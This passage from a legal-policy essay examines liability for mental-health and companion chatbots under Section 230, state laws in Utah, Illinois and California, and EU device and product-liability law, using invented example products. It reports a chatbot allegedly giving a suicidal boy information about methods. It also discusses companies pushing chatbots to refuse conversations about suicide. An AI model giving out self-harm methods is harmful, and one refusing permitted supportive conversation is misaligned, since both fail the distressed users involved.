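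Masnick wants a "targeted" shield for companies that provide mental health support, which he says would be compatible with forbidding chatbots to pose as licensed professionals. He also doubts that courts can tell which conversation caused a death, since about half of people who die by suicide had denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or month. But judging a conversation afterwards is a different task from predicting suicide. A doctor who cannot say which patients will attempt suicide may still recognise that nobody should have given a suicidal boy information about methods.

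In *Raine*, the family's lawyers use the detector's 377 flags against OpenAI, much as Stratton Oakmont used Prodigy's scanning software and Board Leaders against the company.

The comparison with Prodigy fits less well for a company that does nothing. CompuServe was nearly safe from libel suits because it did not review what it carried, so the Prodigy ruling made moderation look unwise. A chatbot company without a detector faces the claim that leaving it out was a design defect, and its lawyers can't promise that doing nothing is safe. The Prodigy ruling therefore gave companies a stronger reason to stop moderating than the chatbot lawsuits give them to leave out detectors.

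### Chatbots write their own replies

Prodigy was sued over a user's post, but a chatbot's reply comes from the company's own model. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information that someone else provided. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information is a provider of it.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, quotes him and reports that Miers largely agrees. Miers calls chatbot companies "at least partial 'creators'" of what their models write, which puts them outside Section 230's protection, and wants a new immunity for generative AI.

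Under Section 230, the victim of a false post can still sue whoever wrote it, if they can find that person. But the law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that if AI companies were immune for libellous output, the victim would have no recourse "against anyone". The Raines would be in the same position if an immunity covered what ChatGPT told their son, because there is no other author to sue.

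One objection to this applies when users help produce the harmful answer. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators. Miers finds it hard to justify liability if a company had reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately got around them. That is a fair argument for reducing or denying damages in such cases, but it doesn't require immunity, because a jury can already consider the user's behavior.

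Other critics doubt that Section 230 is a good model. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that decades of Section 230 cases have "short-circuited" the question of whether online activity is speech. Public Knowledge, the advocacy group that published *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, shares the worry about clumsy rules but thinks Section 230 does not protect generative AI.

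### What courts have decided about AI output

No court seems to have applied Section 230 to words that a chatbot composed. A policy researcher told Fortune (2025) that Character Technologies did not raise it in the *Garcia* case, and took this as a sign that companies doubt it would work.

The closest ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which people who had lost money in a stock scam alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the text and made some of the images in the scammers' advertisements. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, because the language was "still the creation of Meta" even if the scammers had inspired it. In a companion case the same day, he held that Section 230 did protect Meta when its algorithms merely spread advertisements that scammers had written.

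In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), Goldman suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that anything new a model writes falls outside Section 230. The plaintiffs still lost in June because federal securities law barred their claims. The law firm Katten cautions in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) that Seeborg had only assumed the allegations were true, and that his decision does not bind other courts. Still, a chatbot company would have a harder time than Meta claiming immunity, because its model usually writes the whole reply.

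Courts have otherwise applied ordinary libel law. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. OpenAI won a similar case in Georgia in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings and on OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce false answers, which showed that the company had not been negligent.

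The Georgia ruling was the opposite of Prodigy's because the company's attempt to prevent harm helped it. This suggests that companies can benefit from taking care under negligence law, even without a special shield. The ruling is less reassuring about strict liability, which can apply even when a company has been careful.

Even a company that wins may first have to pay for years of litigation, and a small one may settle a weak claim because it can't afford to fight. Masnick considers early dismissal the main benefit of Section 230. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply the law, which made that benefit less certain. On Techdirt, Masnick called the ruling "a huge deal". If Congress copied Section 230's wording for chatbots, a West Coast company that was wrongly denied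 the shield in federal court might have to go to trial before an appeals court could correct the mistake.

### Unconditional and conditional shields

A reader who commented on Techdirt's later post wanted law that "doesn't punish good faith attempts, but does punish bad faith or negligent ones", and objected that a shield like Section 230 would protect all three kinds of attempt. This distinction matters in the perverse case from the earlier invented figures, where a feature costing $2 million a year cut serious harms from 100 to 60 but raised expected liability from $5 million to $12 million. The table gives the company's yearly costs in millions of dollars and omits revenue.

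| Rule | Without the feature | With the feature | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 5 | 14 | Leave it out |
| Shield for every chatbot company | 0 | 2 | Leave it out |
| Shield only for companies whose feature meets a standard | 5 | 2 | Build it |

The unconditional shield removes the penalty for helping, but the company still has to pay for the feature. It will build one that brings in more than the $2 million it costs, so Miers and Yeh's proposal could work for features that users will pay for, but not for those that protect people without attracting them.

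An unconditional shield could also lead to more harm. In the earlier example where courts often make companies pay, the feature cuts expected liability from $100 million to $75 million, so the company builds it. Once immune, the company would save $2 million by leaving the feature out, and 40 more people a year would be seriously harmed.

England's Defamation Act 1996, passed in the same year as Section 230, offers a conditional defence. As quoted in *Godfrey v Demon*, it protects someone who was not the author, editor or publisher of a statement, but only if they took reasonable care and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a libel. Requiring reasonable care would be useful in a defence for chatbot companies, but the condition about knowledge would be harmful. A company would lose the defence if it detected that a user was in danger, so it would have a reason not to check for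 signs of danger.

A conditional shield also needs a standard for companies to meet, and a bad one could produce the chatbots that Miers and Yeh fear. If the standard required chatbots to show a crisis number whenever someone mentioned suicide, companies would do that and might neglect the passing remarks that Peart and colleagues tested. A standard based on how well a chatbot responds in realistic conversations would be better, but somebody would have to update it as models change. The company might also have to prove in court that it complied, which would lose much of the benefit of early dismissal. Utah already gives makers of mental health chatbots an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove.

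A narrower option is to copy only paragraph (c)(2). Under such a law, detecting a suicidal user, offering a referral or alerting a chosen contact in good faith would not itself create liability, but companies would remain responsible for what their chatbots write. The Raines could still sue over the information about suicide methods, but not over OpenAI's referrals. The hardest question would be whether they could use the 377 flags as evidence. If they could not, a company could detect danger and ignore it without consequence, so the protection would have to cover only companies that acted on what they found.

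## Statutes on therapy chatbots and software liability in the United States and Europe

Utah, Illinois and California each passed a law in 2025 that affects chatbots and mental health. Utah offers an affirmative defence to companies that take precautions, but it mainly covers accusations of practising therapy without a licence, so a bereaved family could still sue. In the European Union, an older regulation on medical devices and a new directive on product liability apply to therapy chatbots. A company can avoid duties that depend on its claims by saying nothing about benefits, but this helps much less with duties that depend on how the chatbot works or whom it injures.

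### Utah's defence for documented safety policies

Utah's law, HB 452, passed unanimously and took effect on 7 May 2025, according to the Standard-Examiner. Its sponsor, Jefferson Moss, was excited by the idea of a "therapist in your pocket" when mental health professionals were scarce, but he worried about sensitive data, advertising and deception.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) define a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like those a person would have in confidence with a licensed therapist. It must also be true either that the supplier claims the chatbot can provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or that "a reasonable person would believe" it can. Banter's company could therefore fall under the law because of how its chatbot behaves, even if the company makes no such claim. Chatbots that produce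 only scripted output are exempt, so the law would probably not have covered the original Woebot.

Suppliers must tell users that the chatbot is an AI before first use, after a break of seven days, and whenever users ask. They may not sell users' messages or health information, and may share them only in limited cases. Suppliers may show labelled ads, but may not use what people write to choose or tailor the ads, except to advertise the chatbot itself. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation.

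The advertising rule gives companies a financial reason not to make chatbots that resemble therapists. If a user mentions insomnia, Haven's company cannot use that to show her a mattress advertisement, but under this law Banter's company can, as long as no reasonable person would take Banter for a mental health service. The lost advertising revenue is probably small for a national company, since the rule protects only people in Utah.

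To use the affirmative defence, a supplier has to prove four things:

1. It created, maintained and implemented a written safety policy.
2. It keeps documents on the chatbot's underlying models and training data, its compliance with health privacy rules, its data practices, and its continuing work on accuracy, reliability, fairness and safety.
3. It filed the policy with the state's Division of Consumer Protection.
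4. It was following everything in the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and cannot do, and describe the supplier's procedures on 15 matters.

| Subject | Procedures the policy must describe |
|---|---|
| Development and testing | Involving licensed therapists; following clinical best practice; testing before release and regularly afterwards that the output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed professional; regular objective reviews of safety, accuracy and efficacy |
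| Danger | Identifying foreseeable harms; preventing or reducing them; assessing and responding to risks to users and others; responding in real time to acute physical danger; letting users report harmful conversations |
| Information for users | Giving instructions for safe use; making sure users know they are talking to an AI; making sure they understand its purpose and limits |
| Priorities and compliance | Putting users' mental health and safety before engagement metrics or profit; preventing discrimination; following privacy and consumer protection rules |

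The condition about engagement metrics addresses concerns about engagement more directly than anything in the Illinois or California laws. It is weaker than it sounds because the supplier writes the procedure and the law does not require the state to approve it. A company could let its safety team veto risky changes and still reward its other employees for increasing return visits.

The testing condition could be very demanding. Suppose that therapy seriously harms one client in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that its chatbot does no worse, a company would need about

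3 / 0.001 = 3,000

test users without a single serious harm. Scripted test conversations are much cheaper, and may be enough because the condition concerns the risk from the chatbot's "output". But they show what the chatbot writes and not what happens to the person reading it.

A supplier that does all this work gets a narrow defence, which applies only to actions under section 58-1-501 of the Utah Code, covering unlawful and unprofessional conduct in licensed occupations. The supplier could use it against an allegation like the Raines' that ChatGPT practised psychology without a licence, but not against their claims for design defect and failure to warn. A plaintiff in an injury suit could also ask for the supplier's own list of foreseeable harms, though the same paperwork might help the supplier show that it took reasonable care. A company weighing the cost against the reduced liability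 might reasonably decide that the defence is not worth having.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

Illinois law depends much less on a company's procedures. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This ban would apply even to a chatbot that had outperformed human therapists in a trial. The Act took effect when it became law on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025).

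Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need the client's written consent to use it for tasks such as note-taking if they record or transcribe a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, "detect emotions or mental states", or produce treatment plans the professional has not approved.

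The restriction on detection is odd as a safety rule. Software that read a client's messages between sessions and alerted the therapist to suicidal thoughts would arguably be detecting a mental state, so the therapist could not use it, even though therapists are better placed than most people to act on such an alert. The law may therefore discourage developers from building a wellbeing feature, as well as from making claims about their products.

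Although its title mentions wellness, the Act has no category for wellness products. It exempts publicly available self-help and educational material that does not "purport to offer" therapy. But it defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health, and an app sold for stress arguably purports to improve mental health. A court would probably read the Act more narrowly, because that reading would also prohibit an unlicensed yoga teacher from advertising classes for stress, which legislators almost certainly did not intend. Still, a cautious lawyer might worry about using the words "manage stress" in Illinois, even though the FDA gives them as an example of a wellness claim.

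A company gains more from saying nothing about benefits under this Act than it does in Utah. The Act concerns services provided *to* improve mental health, which suggests that purpose matters. Banter could comfort a distressed user for an hour without its company offering therapy, in which case the Act would not protect that user.

The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act gives users no right to sue and does not specify how to count violations. If each Illinois user counted as one violation, a company with 100 users there could owe up to $1 million, more than Yara ever raised. A start-up might find it cheaper to block Illinois users than to wait for a court to interpret "improve".

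According to the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, Nevada has a similar law that forbids AI systems from providing mental healthcare or claiming that they can, and sets fines of up to $15,000.

Illinois's Act also has no exemption for research, so a university that wanted to test a chatbot like Therabot on local residents would have to consider whether it was offering therapy to the public. This makes it harder to find out whether the products the state bans would work. A later Illinois bill, HB 5003, proposes a limited exemption, on the grounds that research with safeguards can advance knowledge without weakening consumer protection.

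### California's suicide-prevention protocol

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like replies and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Because the definition depends on how a chatbot works, Haven and Banter would both qualify however their companies described them. ChatGPT probably would too, because the exemption for productivity tools covers only chatbots that people use solely for productivity.

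The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

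SB 243's central duty concerns suicide. An operator must "prevent a companion chatbot on its companion chatbot platform from engaging with users" unless it maintains a protocol. An operator without a protocol therefore cannot offer the chatbot to anybody. The wording is easy to misread as an order to end conversations about suicide, which Miers and Yeh fear companies will do.

California's SB 243 requires an operator's protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The conversation can continue after the referral. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also describes a duty to direct users to helplines. LegiPlex lists a separate Californian bill, AB 1988, titled "crisis interruption pauses", which would make little sense if SB 243 already required companies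 to interrupt conversations.

SB 243 does not force companies to end conversations about suicide, but two parts of the law could encourage them to end such conversations or refuse to have them. First, it does not define suicide content, so a company might worry about a chatbot that asks, as a counsellor would, whether someone has a plan. Refusing to discuss the subject would be safer for the company. Second, from 1 July 2027, operators must report each year on their protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, this wording implies that chatbots should not respond on the subject at all, although the provision only requires operators to report.

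The annual reports must also give the number of crisis referrals, which the state will publish. A high number could mean that a chatbot recognises distress well or that it reacts to any mention of death. But operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which gives them less opportunity to protect themselves by not looking for it.

Legislators removed SB 243's ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use, the part of the bill that dealt most directly with engagement. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version describes the ban, along with independent audits. A later analysis reports that self-reporting had replaced the audits and that the bill had lost some supporters after this and other changes. A company can follow the final law and still optimise for time spent, as long as it gives minors the required reminders.

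New York's law has a narrower definition, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It covers chatbots designed to simulate a relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. If Haven asked a user how she had slept after yesterday's panic attack, that question would help bring Haven under the law. Removing it might exempt Haven, but users would lose something useful. Few companies would remove such a question to avoid the law's duties, which are light and consist mostly of a suicide protocol and reminders that the chatbot is not human.

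California has since considered further rules for children's companion chatbots in SB 1119. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, trade associations called the bill too prescriptive, TechNet said it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said it would burden start-ups disproportionately. The last objection is plausible, because designing a good protocol costs about as much for a company with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million.

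### Intended purpose in European device law

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. The label, instructions, marketing and manufacturer's own clinical evaluation establish that purpose. The definition does not mention how people use the product, whereas the FDA can infer an intended use from a product's design and known uses. According to a recital in the regulation's explanatory preamble, software for "life-style and well-being purposes" is not a medical device, and neither is general-purpose software, even when used in a hospital.

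National representatives interpret these rules in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). Their latest revision came out on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). In a May 2025 draft of it, they explained that the risk of harm does not determine whether software is a device. A chatbot for banter could therefore endanger suicidal users without being a device. But under the draft, software is a device if it tracks a patient's depression with questionnaires and chooses exercises to reduce the symptoms.

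Once software is a device, its functions help determine its risk class, from I to III. The draft assigns class IIb to software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms. If a program adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic findings, it belongs in class III, the highest. The class falls to IIa if a specialist uses the program's output to decide on the therapy.

Medical device law is a problem for a chatbot that treats depression, because the main reason to use a language model is that it adapts to what the user says. A company can avoid this law by promising only relaxation. If it promises treatment, it has a reason to make the chatbot less adaptive or to put a clinician in charge. A clinician might well make the product safer, but would also make it more expensive and less available at night.

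### The new Product Liability Directive

A company can be liable when its chatbot injures someone, even if the chatbot isn't regulated as a medical device. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to let people claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous directive, from 1985, but a substantial modification can bring them under the new rules. A chatbot launched in 2024 might therefore come under the new rules when its company replaces the model.

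According to the EU directive's recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive covers free products if a company supplies them commercially. American courts have not settled whether chatbots are products.

A recital to the directive says that information is not a product, so the directive does not apply to the content of an e-book. A chatbot company could argue that a chatbot's replies are also information, much as Character Technologies argued that they were speech. This argument seems weaker in Europe, because the same recital says that software can cause damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's software has to run to produce each reply. But the recital does not discuss chatbots, so courts will have to decide.

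People can claim compensation for death and personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the recitals, the psychological damage must be medically certified, affect the person's general health, and be serious enough that it could require treatment. A user who develops depression could therefore claim, but one who has become lonelier or wasted hundreds of hours could not.

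#### What makes a chatbot defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, so it does not matter that a particular victim expected nothing. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

- the product's design, instructions and presentation
- its foreseeable use, which includes some misuse and the predictable behaviour of children
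- its ability to keep learning after release
- the needs of the people it is meant for
- whether it failed in its purpose, if its very purpose is to prevent damage.

Haven's claims about its benefits therefore still matter, because advertising is part of the product's presentation. The company also has to consider the needs of the anxious people it is trying to attract. The rule on products meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the recitals, would apply to an app whose sole purpose was to detect suicidal messages and alert a relative. It probably would not apply to Haven merely because Haven includes such a detector.

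Disclaimers give companies little protection. Under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". It also cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use, though a court may reduce an award if the victim was partly at fault.

Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or because its maker later updates it. In California, by contrast, *Ault* lets jurors in a strict liability case hear about later improvements as evidence of a defect. A European court may still consider an update alongside other evidence, but the rule reduces companies' fear that fixing a chatbot will be treated as an admission that it was defective.

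#### How a claimant gets evidence

Suppose a woman in Germany uses Banter for four hours a day and her doctor diagnoses depression. She must prove that Banter was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes these points easier to prove in several ways.

The claimant first presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps her medical records, her chats and some published research. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The company may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying information it already holds. A company that never studied its users' mental health might have to search its conversation logs and count how many people mentioned self-harm.

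If the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that Banter was defective. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows whether courts will apply this presumption to technical lapses or only when key information is missing. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused her illness if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage.

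If she still finds the science too difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her depression, is likely, and the court will presume it. She does not have to explain how the model works. According to the recitals, national courts often require a high degree of probability. A claimant with a 60 per cent chance of being right might lose under that standard, but here the company would have to rebut the presumption. It could do so with evidence that she had been depressed for years, as OpenAI has argued about Adam Raine.

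A company can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company gains nothing from its own ignorance alone. It might still gain if nobody outside the company could study its chatbot, which was Wagner's worry about chemicals. The order to compile existing records weakens the incentive to remain ignorant but does not remove it, because the directive does not require a company to run a new study.

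#### Delays and further proposals

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and some were late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* five days before the deadline that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Januschewsky, a solo software developer, thinks these rules matter more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act does.

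The EU abandoned a separate AI liability proposal, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviews a member of the European Parliament about the gaps this left. Lawmakers were split over reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A Green member said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative". The comparison fits a chatbot that gives out suicide methods better than one that responds clumsily to sadness, because people disagree about what a safe product would do in the second case.

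### One stress-support chatbot under all of these laws

Suppose Haven's company sells the same chatbot under three descriptions. The software is identical each time and holds long, sympathetic conversations that it remembers.

| Law | "Treats anxiety disorders" | "Helps you manage stress" | "Fun to talk to" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Covered | Covered if people would take it for help with a mental health condition | Same test, harder to meet |
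| Illinois therapy law | Illegal | Unclear, probably legal | Probably legal |
| California SB 243 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU device regulation | Medical device, possibly in the highest class | Not a device | Not a device |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for defects; courts consider the claim and anxious users' needs | Liable for defects; courts consider the milder claim | Liable for defects in foreseeable use |

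Dropping the word "treats" makes the biggest difference, because it takes the product out of European device law and probably makes it legal in Illinois. Dropping "stress" as well has a smaller benefit, mostly in Illinois and Utah. A company can therefore usually say that its product helps with everyday stress, but only in vague terms, as under the FDA's policy.

In California, users can sue if a chatbot should have referred them to a crisis line and its failure to do so caused them an injury. They can sue even if the company called the chatbot a game and said nothing about therapy.

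Under the Product Liability Directive, a company reduces its exposure only slightly by not claiming that its chatbot is therapeutic. The public may expect less of an entertainment product, and a company outside medical device law has fewer mandatory safety rules to break, so a claimant has fewer ways to get the court to presume a defect. But it is still foreseeable that unhappy people will confide in a sympathetic chatbot sold as entertainment. The company may also have no clinical trial to use in its defence.

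Designing a chatbot to keep people talking carries the least legal risk under the Illinois law and European device law, because neither restricts how long conversations last if the maker promises no therapy or treatment. Utah's condition about engagement metrics matters only to suppliers that want the defence. The directive could make such designs more expensive in Europe, since a claimant with a medically recognised illness can argue that the features that kept her talking were the defect, and can ask the court to order the company to disclose usage data that would help prove it.
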